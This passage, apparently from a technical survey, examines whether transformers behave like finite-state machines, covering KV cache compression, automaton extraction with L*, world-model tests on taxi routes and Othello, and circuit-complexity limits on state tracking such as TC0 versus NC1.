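where $x_t^l$ is the vector that enters the layer for the current token. They then replace the vector $h_t^l$ with a matrix that has $g(t)$ rows. Setting $g(t) = 1$ gives an ordinary recurrent network. Setting $g(t) = t$ gives a transformer, with one row of keys and values per token. They regard language models as having an unbounded state, even though training uses a fixed length, because the models discard nothing and only the available memory limits the input.

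This description is correct, but it fits any program that reads its input in order, so we can't use it to determine whether a transformer keeps a parity bit or recounts the ones. For example, it fits Program B, which stores the string and counts the ones again for every answer. Program B's state is the string, and its update rule appends a symbol.

It would be more informative if a model performed as well with a much smaller cache. Oren and colleagues tested this by limiting the number of rows in the cache. When the cache is full, their method, TOVA, drops the token with the lowest attention score at each step. On inputs of 4,096 tokens, models of about 7 billion parameters predicted the text of books almost as well with 512 rows as with the full cache. They needed about 2,048 rows to answer questions about details in scientific papers. Oren and colleagues conclude that in practice transformers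 often behave like recurrent networks with a bounded state.

A limited cache has a fixed size, but 512 rows still take up 0.28 gigabytes in LLaMA-2-7B. The rows are a selection of old entries, each tied to a particular token, and are nothing like a compact variable such as "odd". Similar average scores also don't show that the limited-cache and full-cache versions of a model have the same behavioural states.

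Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025) show this last problem in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*. They compressed prompts that contained several instructions and found that some instructions failed much sooner than others, depending on the compression method and the model. In one experiment, the prompt began with an instruction not to reveal its contents, followed by a second instruction about how to respond. Under some methods, the models kept following the second instruction at high compression but revealed the prompt when asked. A score based only on the second instruction would have missed this failure.

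*Compression Barriers in Autoregressive Transformers* (Haris and Onak, 2025) proves that computing attention over $n$ tokens, even approximately, requires memory proportional to $n$ in the worst case, provided the vectors have enough dimensions. The proof stores an arbitrary table of bits in the values, one row per token, and gives the tokens keys that are nearly at right angles to one another. A query that is a large multiple of the fifth key then puts nearly all its weight on the fifth token, so the attention output reveals the fifth row. Because any row might be needed later, the memory must hold the entire table. The result does not apply to attention restricted to a window of recent tokens, because that attention ignores everything outside the window.

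Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention under Bounded Key-Query Similarity*, point out that in trained models, queries rarely align closely with any key once the first token is set aside. If a method must choose which tokens to keep before the query arrives, the number it needs in the worst case grows roughly as $e^{R^2}$, where $R^2$ is the maximum key norm times the maximum query norm, divided by $\sqrt{d}$. For the similarities they measured, the exponent falls to about $0.6R^2$. With typical key and query norms of 15 and $d = 128$, this reduces the estimate from over 400 million tokens to about 150,000, ignoring constant factors, which still guarantees little at ordinary context lengths.

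Both theoretical results concern the accuracy of the attention output, which is a stricter requirement than a correct final answer, so they cannot rule out a small set of behavioural states.

### Position and depth

The function $\varphi$ is the same at every step, so the cache formally has a single update rule. But the rule of a small state machine must also depend only on the current state and symbol, and position information can interfere with that.

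GPT-2 small adds one of 1,024 learned position vectors to each token's vector. A 1 at position 3 is therefore a different input from a 1 at position 500, and the network may go from "odd" to "even" at the first but not at the second. Zhang and colleagues call this non-determinism, although it involves no randomness. Two states are enough to describe the network only if it has learned to treat all positions alike. Otherwise, the machine might need a separate state for each combination of parity and position, which is up to 2,048 states for strings of 1 to 1,024 symbols.

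The model also has no vector for position 1,025. If it drops the oldest token to make room, every remaining token moves down one position and its vector changes, so the model has to recompute the cache instead of appending to it.

Depth is a more serious problem. In a recurrent layer, each update starts from the result of the previous one. In a transformer layer, the new key and value depend only on the vector that the layer below produced for the current token. Older entries in the same layer can therefore influence only higher layers.

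A transformer that performs one transition of the parity machine per layer can make only as many transitions in sequence as it has layers. In a 12-layer model, the cache may receive a thousand updates, but no piece of information passes through more than 12 layers on its way to an output. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (Fan, Lavril et al., 2020) describes the same limit, explaining that information has to move up one layer every time a transformer updates its state.

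One study compared a standard transformer with one in which every layer reads a mixture of the outputs of all layers, including the final one, at earlier positions. This lets the network update the same information repeatedly, though its memory still grows as the sequence gets longer. Both models were tested on tracking an agent's position on a small grid through a series of random moves and turns, and on running programs of 100 simple statements.

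| Task | Standard transformer | LSTM | Transformer with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 68% | – | 100% |
| Programs with 3 variables | 33.7% | 82.8% | 99.1% |
| Programs with 5 variables | 37.5% | 32.1% | 92.6% |

Increasing the standard transformer's layers from four to eight raised its score on three variables to only 47.4%. The LSTM could update its state at every step, but its score fell sharply with five variables. Fan and colleagues attribute this drop to having to store all the values in one vector. Repeated updates and a fixed size are therefore separate properties, and on these tasks the updates helped while the fixed size probably hurt.

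The experiments don't show that a standard transformer can't do the tasks. As Fan and colleagues note, it could work out the agent's position from the whole list of actions at once, without following the agent step by step. Other designs change the memory itself. For example, *Transformer-FSQ* (2026) notes that linear attention replaces the cache with a fixed-size state. A standard model can also feed its state back through text by writing out intermediate steps.

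### Every context as a state

It is easy to describe a finite-state machine that reproduces a language model exactly. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) makes every possible context a state. Each state has one arrow per token, leading to the context with that token appended. If the context is at its maximum length, the oldest token drops out. Each arrow has the probability that the model assigns to its token.

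With two symbols and a maximum length of three, there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states, and Zekri and colleagues show the full transition table for a small trained model of this size. With 50,000 tokens and a maximum length of 1,000, there are about $50{,}000^{1{,}000}$, or $10^{4699}$, states. Most of these contexts are nonsense. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates the number of plausible ones as $T b^{K-1}$, where $T$ is the number of tokens, $K$ is the maximum length and $b$ is the number of tokens that could reasonably come next. Even if $b$ were only 10, about $10^{1004}$ states would remain.

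The machine would explain little even if someone could draw it. Its arrows are the same for every model with the same vocabulary and maximum length, whether trained or not. Everything the model has learned is in the probabilities, which the machine lists separately for each context. A few general facts follow from the machine being finite. For example, Pakniyat shows that a model which always chooses the most likely token must eventually repeat itself, because it will run out of new contexts. But this argument gives no tighter limit on how long that takes than the number of contexts.

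A useful state machine would have to group many contexts into each state. For example, *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (2024) groups token sequences by meaning. Behavioural equivalence groups them by their effect on later outputs, and for parity it reduces all of them to two states.

### Behavioural states without a stored state

The best defence of state machines for transformers comes from Adriaensen and Maene, who argue that a transformer which recognises a regular language must simulate a state, even though it has no recurrent connections. They suggest that its forward pass computes the generalised transition function, which maps a whole string to the state at its end. If the task is to track whether the number of 1s is odd or even, this function maps 1 0 1 1 to "odd" without going through the earlier states.

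If a transformer gives the correct parity for every string, the two-state machine predicts all its answers regardless of the size of the cache, so it is correct as a claim about behaviour. Leaving out most of the stored numbers is not enough reason to reject the machine, since machines extracted from recurrent networks also leave out most of the hidden vector.

In a recurrent network, two prefixes in different behavioural states must have different hidden vectors, because only the hidden vector connects a prefix to later outputs. In a transformer, their last-layer vectors need not differ. The faulty network in the L\* example, which outputs "odd" only for strings with exactly one 1, outputs "even" for both the empty prefix and 1 1, although these are different behavioural states. A recurrent network with this behaviour must have different hidden vectors for the two prefixes, but a transformer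 could have the same last-layer vector for both (with a start marker standing in for the empty prefix), because later positions can still access earlier ones through the cache.

Probes may find state information somewhere in a transformer, but the state machine does not specify which layer to probe, or whether later positions use that information or recompute it from the tokens. The generalised transition function also does not specify how the network computes the state from the string. The network could combine short stretches of the input in successive layers, count the ones across the whole string, or rely on memorised examples. These methods can agree on every training string and still fail on different new ones.

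## What automaton extraction finds when it is applied to transformers

In 2024, two groups extracted state machines from transformers. Zhang and colleagues trained a recurrent network to imitate each transformer, then extracted the machine from that network. Adriaensen and Maene, in *Extracting Finite State Machines from Transformers*, applied L\* directly to the transformer. Both groups recovered small, correct machines for many simple languages. Parity was a problem in both studies because extraction appeared to succeed on transformers that had never learned the task.

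### A recurrent imitator

Zhang and colleagues trained BERT, a widely used encoder, to accept or reject strings from 16 regular languages. BERT's classification vector has no update rule, so they added a second network with one, usually a simple recurrent network. Its hidden state is as wide as the classification vector, and a frozen copy of BERT's output layer turns that state into an answer. They trained this network to give the same answer as BERT and to end each string with a hidden state close to BERT's classification vector. They then used Weiss and colleagues' L\*-based method to extract a state machine from the second network.

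About half of the strings in each data set belong to the language, so guessing would match the correct labels about half the time.

| Language | Transformer agrees with language | Imitator agrees with transformer | Machine agrees with transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight languages, including Tomita 1, 2, 4 and 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Brackets nested up to 2 deep | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Brackets nested up to 4 deep | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
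| Tomita 3 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Tomita 5 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Tomita 6 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Binary numbers divisible by 3 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Binary numbers divisible by 5 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Parity | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.996 |

The extracted machines are excellent when the transformer learned the language. For Tomita 4, the strings without three zeros in a row, the extracted diagram is correct. The transformer failed on the last five languages in the table, where a string's membership depends on a remainder that keeps changing along the string.

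Most of the languages need fewer than ten states, but the machines extracted for the harder ones had around 30. Divisibility by 3, for example, needs only three states, one per remainder. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the transformer memorised common patterns instead of learning the rule. The size of the machine is weak evidence for this conclusion, though it may be right. The machine for divisibility by 3 disagrees with the transformer on 31% of strings, so its states are unlikely to be a list of what the transformer memorised. L\* also adds states whenever it finds an irregular error, and here the errors may come from the imitator, which disagrees with the transformer on 35% of strings. Tomita 3 is better evidence for memorisation, because its extracted machine is also large but agrees with the transformer on 97% of strings.

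Matching the vectors during training raises the machine's agreement with the transformer on Tomita 6 from 0.51 to 0.76. Zhang and colleagues take this as support for treating the two vector spaces as equivalent. However, the training compares the vectors only at the end of each string, so when the imitator reads 1 0 1 1, its state after the third symbol need not correspond to anything the transformer computes for that string.

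### An unexplained score on parity

The parity row is hard to make sense of because the machine comes from the imitator, yet it agrees with the transformer on 99.63% of strings while the imitator agrees on only 49.94%. If both figures come from the same strings, the machine and the imitator would agree on about half of them. Out of 10,000 strings, the machine would differ from the transformer on 37. On the other 9,963, the machine and the imitator agree exactly when the imitator agrees with the transformer. Across all 10,000, they would therefore agree on between 4,957 and 5,031.

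Zhang and colleagues do not explain this, and they do not show the machine extracted for parity. One possibility is that the transformer gave the same answer to nearly every string, which would also explain its 50% score on a balanced data set. A one-state machine could then match it almost perfectly, and L\* can return such a machine if the search stops too early. But a constant answer should have been easy for the imitator to learn, so this explanation is incomplete. Either way, the 99.63% figure is not evidence that the transformer tracks parity, since it gets parity right only half the time.

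### Applying L\* to the transformer itself

Adriaensen and Maene object to using a second network to imitate the transformer. They argue that Weiss and colleagues' extraction method works on any network that classifies strings, as long as its state vectors can be divided into groups with one output each. A transformer's last-layer vectors meet this condition. If the transformer's forward pass already computes the generalised transition function, as they suggest, a second network only adds another source of error.

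They tested this on three very small transformers per language, each with one layer, four attention heads and a residual stream 16 numbers wide. The training set for each language had 10,000 strings of 32 symbols. In the first version of the study, the network had to output the correct machine's state at every position. The last three columns of this table give the average agreement between the machines and their transformers on strings of different lengths.

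| Language | States needed | States extracted | 10 symbols | 100 symbols | 1,000 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only ones | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| First symbol is 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Walk on a row of 2 cells | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Walk on a row of 3 cells | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Brackets nested 1 deep | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Brackets nested up to 2 deep | 4 | 4 (two runs timed out) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
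| Length divisible by 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Length divisible by 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Parity | 2 | 2 (one run timed out) | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

Every extraction that finished returned a machine of the right size, even when the transformer fails on longer strings. On the task of recognizing strings whose length is divisible by 3, the extracted machine agrees with the transformer on 1,000-symbol strings less often than it would if its state were chosen at random from three.

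### The right machine for a network that fails at parity

Two of the three parity runs produced the correct two-state machine. The machines agreed with their transformers 98% of the time on strings of ten symbols, but little more often than chance on longer strings. In the revised version of the study, which measures agreement on the last ten positions of 100-symbol strings, they agreed about 50% of the time.

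The search can accept the wrong machine because it may never try a long string. As in the earlier parity example, L\* proposes the two-state machine after only five strings, none longer than two symbols. The equivalence check then starts from the empty prefix and adds one symbol at a time, but it extends only the first prefix to reach each combination of cell and machine state. Suppose the cells already separate the "even" vectors from the "odd" ones. The prefix 1 reaches the odd cell. The prefixes 0, 1 0 and 1 1 all reach combinations already visited, so the search ends and accepts the machine. If the first split creates more cells, the search tries a few more short strings. In one set of runs, the two successful extractions took 0.11 and 0.12 seconds.

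A short search like this has some justification in a recurrent network, because prefixes with nearby vectors should usually have similar futures. In a transformer, later positions never use the last-layer vectors. Two of these vectors can therefore be close without giving us any reason to expect similar answers 50 symbols later, when attention is averaging over 50 positions and the string is longer than any in training.

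The parity run that timed out may be more informative than the two that finished. Adriaensen and Maene note that a large, unfinished machine can represent the transformer slightly better than the correct machine does. They conclude that their method finds the correct machine whenever the transformer has learned the language. But the method can also find the correct machine when the transformer hasn't learned the language, so a correct machine is not evidence that it has. Comparing the machine with the network on long strings takes little effort and reveals the mismatch, as their own tests did.

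### Missing reject states

Extraction is most useful when it finds an unexpected machine. Adriaensen and Maene also trained transformers only on strings that belong to the language, just as a language model trains only on human-written text. Many of their languages have a reject state that no symbol leads out of. In the language of strings with only ones, a single zero leads to that state. The training strings never contain a zero, so they give the transformer no example of what should follow a zero.

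For all three transformers for this language, extraction returned the correct machine without its reject state. This smaller machine agreed with the transformers on every test string of length 100, but the transformers' accuracy against the correct labels on those strings was zero. The language of strings that start with 1 showed the same pattern, with an accuracy of 0.42. This error cannot occur for parity, whose machine has no reject state because any string can be extended to one with an odd number of ones.

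A common way of scoring transformers can miss this error because it counts a string as rejected once the network marks any symbol as illegal, and ignores later predictions. With brackets nested at most one deep, a network could mark a second opening bracket as illegal, make its later predictions as if that bracket had never appeared, and still get a perfect score. L\* also compares the outputs after the illegal symbol, so the missing state is visible in the extracted machines.

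### Merging and separating prefixes

Vafa and colleagues studied larger generative models by starting from a known automaton instead of extracting one. They tested whether a model treats prefixes that lead to the same state as equivalent and distinguishes prefixes that lead to different states.

Their main automaton is a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives a taxi ride's origin and destination, followed by turns such as N or SW. Each state combines the current intersection with the destination, so there are about 21 million states. They trained GPT-2-style transformers, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, on three kinds of route.

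The compression test uses two routes that lead to the same state. The model generates 30 continuations of the first route, using only turns to which it assigns a probability above 1%. The pair fails if any of those turns has a probability below 1% after the second route. The distinction test uses two different states and compares the continuations that separate them on the map with those that separate them in the model. Precision is the share of the model's separating continuations that also separate the states on the map, and recall is the share of the map's separating continuations that also separate the states in the model.

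| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with noise | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three models almost always choose a legal next turn, but even the best one fails the compression test for half the states. With one-turn continuations, the same model scores 100%, so its errors appear only in longer continuations, as in the disk-dropping game.

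The scores also relate to practical failures. Vafa and colleagues sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with the legal turn it considered least likely. The model trained on shortest paths completed only 6% of its routes legally when 10% of turns were replaced, while the model trained on random walks completed 51% even when 75% were replaced. In the board game Othello, a model trained on synthetic games scored 0.98 on compression and one trained on championship games scored 0.00, although both nearly always proposed legal moves. Large language models of the time also scored poorly on a seating puzzle. GPT-4 scored only 0.21 on compression, although it solved every fully specified puzzle.

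Vafa and colleagues infer from such results that the models' internal picture of the map is incoherent. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, disagree after examining the random-walk model. They read the current intersection from the model's activations for 146 pairs of routes in the compression test. The reading was correct for both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. When they moved the destination further away without changing the routes, which lengthened the continuations, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, but the intersections remained readable in 99.8% of cases.

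They attribute the failures to conditions that were rare in training, such as being 60 moves into a ride and still far from the destination. The signal for the current location weakens there, and the model confuses one intersection with another. They also find that the model updates its estimate of the location from its estimates at several recent positions. Erasing those estimates makes the current location harder to read, while erasing the past moves does not. These estimates are fairly close to a mechanistic state, but they are spread over several positions, and no test of outputs could have found them.

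The two papers partly answer different questions. Some continuation separates the two routes in the model's outputs, so strictly speaking they lead to different behavioural states, although a small change in probability can count as a failure under the 1% threshold. Beckmann and colleagues make a good case that the outputs are poor evidence about the internal map.

### Training transformers to merge prefixes

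Several later studies try to improve compression or look for it inside the network. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that ordinary training doesn't push a transformer to compress the past, because attention can always look it up again. They add a small network that predicts the last-layer vector at the next position from the current vector and the next token. They prove that if this prediction and the usual next-token prediction are both perfect, the last-layer vector contains everything about the past needed to predict the future.

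The small network's prediction supplies the transition between last-layer vectors that extraction needs. If the prediction is accurate, prefixes with similar vectors should also have similar successors, so a short equivalence search would be easier to trust. But in ordinary use the transformer runs without the small network and still reads its key-value cache, so the transition would describe how the vectors change without being the operation that changes them.

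Better merging of prefixes with the same future can also slightly reduce distinction precision. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports this effect in models trained on the shortest taxi routes to predict several tokens ahead, and adds a second training method to limit it.

*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) applies the same idea to activations in models that write out intermediate steps. It measures what share of the active feed-forward neurons two prompts have in common. Prompts that lead to the same state share many neurons, while prompts that lead to different states share few, and the paper concludes that the model has recovered the automaton. The overlap shows that the neurons carry information about the state, but it doesn't show that a state passes from one step to the next inside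 the network, because the written steps could carry it instead.

### What a correct machine leaves out

Even a machine that matches nearly every output can misrepresent how a transformer works. The simplest example is the language of strings containing only ones. Its machine has one state for "only ones so far" and another for "there has been a zero", and no symbol leads out of the second state. In Adriaensen and Maene's tests, this machine matched its transformer on random strings of 1,000 symbols.

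Several of the transformer's attention heads put most of their weight on zeros, which suggests that the network detects a zero again at every position instead of storing the fact that one has appeared. In a one-layer transformer, the influence of a single symbol shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the string length, so a lone zero should eventually have too little effect. Adriaensen and Maene tested a zero followed by a long run of ones. From position 54, the transformer's output was the same as if there had been no zero. Random strings almost never contain such a run, which explains the perfect agreement. The transformer for strings that start with 1 failed in a similar way from position 132.

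The two-state machine still describes the transformer's behavior on random strings well, but it does not predict the failure at position 54, because a state machine cannot lose a state gradually.

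## How parallel layers can replace step-by-step state updates

A transformer that performs one transition per layer runs out of layers on any long string. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) notes that a network can sometimes avoid this by applying a simpler function that gives the combined effect of many updates, without computing the states in between. Liu and colleagues prove that every finite-state machine has a shortcut, which they define as a solution whose depth grows more slowly than the length of the input.

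Some shortcuts are impractical because the network would have to be too wide. A network of fixed depth could memorise the answer to every string, but there are $2^{100}$ binary strings of 100 symbols. A network could instead process 10 symbols in each of 10 layers, with a width of about $2^{10}$, but the same method for 10,000 symbols means processing 100 symbols in each of 100 layers, with a width of about $2^{100}$. Liu and colleagues therefore look for shortcuts whose width grows no faster than a fixed power of the string's length.

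### Composing moves

Suppose a ball is in one of three boxes. The symbol a swaps the contents of boxes 1 and 2, and b swaps the contents of boxes 2 and 3. The state is the box that holds the ball. If the ball starts in box 1, the input a b a a b a b a takes it through boxes 2, 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 2.

Each symbol is also a map from states to states. We can write a as 213 and b as 132, where the three digits give the final box of a ball that starts in box 1, 2 or 3, respectively. Doing a and then b moves a ball from box 1 to 3, from 2 to 1 and from 3 to 2, so the combined map is 312. We can work out the combined map without knowing where the ball is.

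Composition is associative, so moves can be grouped in any way as long as they stay in order. Eight moves can be combined into four pairs, then two groups of four, then one map for all eight. This takes three rounds instead of eight steps because a layer can combine all the pairs in a round at once.

A transformer usually has to produce an output at every position, so Liu and colleagues use a version that updates every position in every round. Each position combines its own map with the map one position back in round 1, two back in round 2 and four back in round 3. The padding before the string holds the map 111, which means "go to box 1".

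| Position | Symbol | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | Ball is in box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 213 | 222 | 222 | 222 | 2 |
| 2 | b | 132 | 312 | 333 | 333 | 3 |
| 3 | a | 213 | 231 | 333 | 333 | 3 |
| 4 | a | 213 | 123 | 312 | 333 | 3 |
| 5 | b | 132 | 312 | 123 | 222 | 2 |
| 6 | a | 213 | 231 | 231 | 111 | 1 |
| 7 | b | 132 | 312 | 231 | 111 | 1 |
| 8 | a | 213 | 231 | 312 | 231 | 2 |

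After round 2, position 4 holds the map for moves 1 to 4 and position 8 holds the map for moves 5 to 8. Round 3 combines them into the map 231. The ball started in box 1, so the first digit gives its final position, box 2.

An entry like 222 amounts to a state because the ball ends in box 2 wherever it started, whereas with 312 the final box still depends on the starting box. Only four of the 24 entries before the last round are states. The network computes the ball's locations after moves 7 and 8 in the same round, so position 8 never uses the location after move 7.

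One transformer layer can carry out each round. One attention head reads the position's own map, another reads the map at the right distance back, and the feed-forward network composes the two. For a machine with $|Q|$ states, the residual stream needs $2|Q| + 2$ numbers. The three boxes need eight, with three for each map and two for the position. The feed-forward network needs a width of about $|Q|^2$.

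A transformer with $\lceil \log_2 T \rceil$ layers can provably reproduce any finite-state machine on strings of $T$ symbols. Ten layers are enough for 1,000 symbols and twenty for a million.

### One network for every length

The theorem provides a separate network for each maximum length $T$ because the construction needs different weights for each one. It represents positions as points on a circle, and these points get closer together as $T$ grows, so the attention heads need larger weights to tell neighbouring points apart.

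Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) remove this weakness in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*. They prove that, for any given regular language, a single set of weights can recognise the language at every length if the network repeats a block of eight layers $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ times on a string of $n$ symbols and then applies nine final layers. They also keep the residual connections, which Liu and colleagues leave out. The repeated block determines which positions are active in the current round by dividing small integers, which they show a transformer can do in seven layers.

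This method requires more depth. A string of 1,000 symbols takes 89 layers, or 45 if the weights may differ between layers. With differing weights, a string of $n$ symbols needs $4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$ layers, so an ordinary 32-layer model can handle any regular language on strings of up to 64 symbols, and an 80-layer model on strings of up to about 262,000. (Merrill and Sabharwal give 107 and 440,000 because they leave out the rounding up.) These are guarantees for the hardest machines, and many machines need far fewer layers.

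### Counting the ones

Parity needs only one layer, because the order of the symbols doesn't matter. The network can count the ones and check whether the count is odd.

Equal attention to all positions gives only the fraction of ones, which doesn't determine parity by itself, because three ones out of four is the same fraction as six out of eight, but three is odd and six is even. Liu and colleagues add a padding token that absorbs part of the attention, so that each symbol has the same weight at every position, $1/(2T)$, where $T$ is the maximum length. With $T = 4$, the weight is 1/8.

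| Position | Symbol | Attention output | Count | Remainder modulo 2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/8 | 1 | 1 | odd |
| 2 | 0 | 1/8 | 1 | 1 | odd |
| 3 | 1 | 2/8 | 2 | 0 | even |
| 4 | 1 | 3/8 | 3 | 1 | odd |

The feed-forward network then has to output 1 for 1/8, 0 for 2/8, 1 for 3/8 and so on. This function is a zigzag that gets tighter as the strings get longer. Neighbouring counts are 0.125 apart when $T = 4$ but 0.0005 apart when $T = 1{,}000$. They have opposite parities, so rounding to the wrong neighbour gives the wrong answer. Each doubling of the length requires about one more bit of precision, so results in this area often assume "log precision", meaning that the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the length.

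The feed-forward network also gets wider as strings get longer. Its standard units are not periodic, so the construction effectively memorises which counts are odd. It uses four units for each possible count and allows $8T$ units in total, or 8,000 for strings of up to 1,000 symbols. Liu and colleagues point out that a sine function would make this extra width unnecessary, because one wave covers every count. Without one, a network has to learn the answer for each count, and their trained networks did worse on counts that were rare in training.

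### Chains of counters and memory cells

A single count can't track the three boxes because the order of a and b matters. Applying a then b gives 312, but b then a gives 231. Two counters can track the boxes if one controls the other.

Write box 3 as 0 and calculate modulo 3. The symbol a then takes box $p$ to $-p$, and b takes it to $2 - p$. Each move reverses the sign of everything before it, so the box after $t$ moves is

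$$p_t = (-1)^t \left( p_0 + 2(E_t - O_t) \right) \bmod 3$$

where $E_t$ and $O_t$ are the numbers of b's among the even-numbered and odd-numbered moves. In the example, the b's are moves 2, 5 and 7, so $E_8 = 1$ and $O_8 = 2$. The formula gives $1 - 2 = -1$, which is 2 modulo 3, so the ball is in box 2. One counter tracks whether the move number is odd or even, and the other adds or subtracts accordingly. The number of layers doesn't depend on the length of the string.

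A theorem that Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes published in 1965 extends this idea to every finite-state machine. A chain of simpler machines can reproduce any such machine. Each machine in the chain reads the input symbol and the states of the machines before it. Some are memory cells, which keep the last value written to them. The others are reversible machines that don't break down further, which mathematicians call simple groups. Liu and colleagues compare the result to factorising a whole number into primes.

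A transformer can implement a memory cell in one layer, with a head that attends to the most recent symbol that wrote a value. A counter modulo a prime also takes one layer, by the same method as parity. A machine is called solvable if all its reversible parts reduce to such counters. Shuffles of up to four objects are solvable. The smallest group that isn't solvable is $A_5$, which contains the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce.

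Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can reproduce any solvable machine with a depth that depends only on the number of states, $|Q|$. The depth grows as $|Q|^2 \log |Q|$, which is over 300 layers for ten states, ignoring the constant factor. Composing maps takes 20 layers for a million symbols, so the constant-depth method can require many more layers in practice. Its width can also grow exponentially with the number of states, and part of the width still grows with the input length.

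### A row of cells

Attention can simulate some machines with far fewer layers than the Krohn–Rhodes bound. Liu and colleagues prove that two layers are enough to track an agent on a row of cells with a wall at each end, however many cells there are.

An agent starts in the leftmost of three cells and tries to move right, right, right, left. The third move hits the wall, so the agent ends in the middle cell. The first layer computes running totals of right moves minus left moves, which are 1, 2, 3 and 2. The final total would wrongly put the agent in the rightmost cell.

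The second layer uses the running totals to find when the agent was last at a wall. It looks back until the totals have taken as many different values as there are cells, here 1, 2 and 3. Within that stretch, it checks whether the highest or the lowest total occurred more recently. The agent was at the right wall at that point if it was the highest, and at the left wall if it was the lowest. Here the highest total occurred more recently, after the third move, so the agent was at the right wall then. The total has fallen by one since, so the agent is now one cell to the left.

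The depth of two holds only if the second feed-forward network uses max-pooling, which picks out the largest of several numbers. Without max-pooling, that network's depth must grow with the logarithm of the number of cells, or it must be exponentially wider.

### Five objects and the limit of fixed depth

With five boxes and enough different swaps, the ball-tracking machine is no longer solvable, even though it has only five states. Liu and colleagues describe the smallest non-solvable machine as having 60 states, but that counts every element of $A_5$ as a state, while a machine that follows one ball has only one state per box.

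The limit on such machines depends on two classes of problems, defined by the circuits that can solve them. A circuit is an arrangement of logic gates that takes inputs of one fixed length, so solving a problem at every length requires a family of circuits, one for each length. In both classes, the number of gates may grow no faster than a fixed power of the input length.

- In TC0, the depth is the same for every length. A gate can take any number of inputs, and some gates output the value that most of their inputs have.
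- In NC1, each gate takes a limited number of inputs, but the depth can grow with the logarithm of the length.

NC1 contains TC0. A transformer with fixed depth, log precision and width at most polynomial in the input length stays within TC0, because a fixed number of layers of majority gates can compute the long sums in attention.

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) states that tracking all rearrangements of five objects is among the hardest problems in NC1, and *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) states the same for every non-solvable finite group. If a fixed-depth transformer of this kind could solve the problem at every length, the fixed-depth circuits in TC0 could solve every problem in NC1, and the two classes would be equal. Liu and colleagues conclude that no such transformer can reproduce a non-solvable machine at all lengths unless TC0 equals NC1.

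Most researchers expect the classes to differ, but nobody has proved it. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) calls whether they do a 40-year-old open problem. Even if the classes differ, fixed-depth circuits might succeed at infinitely many lengths and fail at others, so *Ceiling of a Task* adopts a stronger assumption for its claims about particular lengths. The theorem also doesn't predict where a given network will fail, and a 32-layer transformer can still handle five objects on short strings.

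*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) translates these results into operations on variables in a computer program.

| Update | Example | Parts needed | Sufficient at fixed depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a value once | let x = 4 | write-once cells | softmax attention with fixed precision |
| Replace a value | x = 4, later x = 2 | memory cells | hard attention with log precision |
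| Change a value using itself | x = x + 5, modulo a fixed number | memory cells and counters | hard attention with log precision |
| Swap among five or more variables | x, y = y, x | non-solvable groups | nothing, unless TC0 equals NC1 |

Hard attention here means an idealised form that puts equal weight on the positions tied for the highest score and none on the rest. The paper proves that transformers with hard attention and log precision can solve every solvable task, using the same network for inputs of any length. Each counter takes eight layers, compared with one in Liu and colleagues' construction, where the weights depend on the length. It isn't known exactly which tasks ordinary softmax attention can solve with log precision. With fixed precision, it fails on some tasks that involve replacing values, although the exact limit depends on how the computer rounds and adds numbers.

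### What training finds

The positive theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will produce them. Liu and colleagues trained transformers that reached over 99% accuracy on all the finite-state machines they tried, including non-solvable ones, on strings of the training length. Merrill and Sabharwal's experiments on $A_5$ also fit the logarithmic theory well. Each doubling of the length a model could handle took about 4.8 more layers, while doubling the width added only about seven symbols to that length.

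Yang and colleagues argue that transformers usually generalise to longer strings only on tasks that C-RASP, a restricted programming language, can express. Fixed-depth shortcuts are built from memory cells and counters modulo a prime. C-RASP can express neither, so we should expect poor length generalisation on both. Training can therefore find a solution that works only for the lengths in the training data, even when a solution for all lengths exists.

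### What to look for inside the network

A researcher who looks for a sequence of states may find little in a network that has learned a shortcut perfectly. If the network composes maps, the state at position $t$ is available only after about $\log_2 t$ rounds. In the box example, a probe for the ball's location could work after round 2 at position 3, but only after round 3 at position 7. A counting network would have the count at every position in the same layer.

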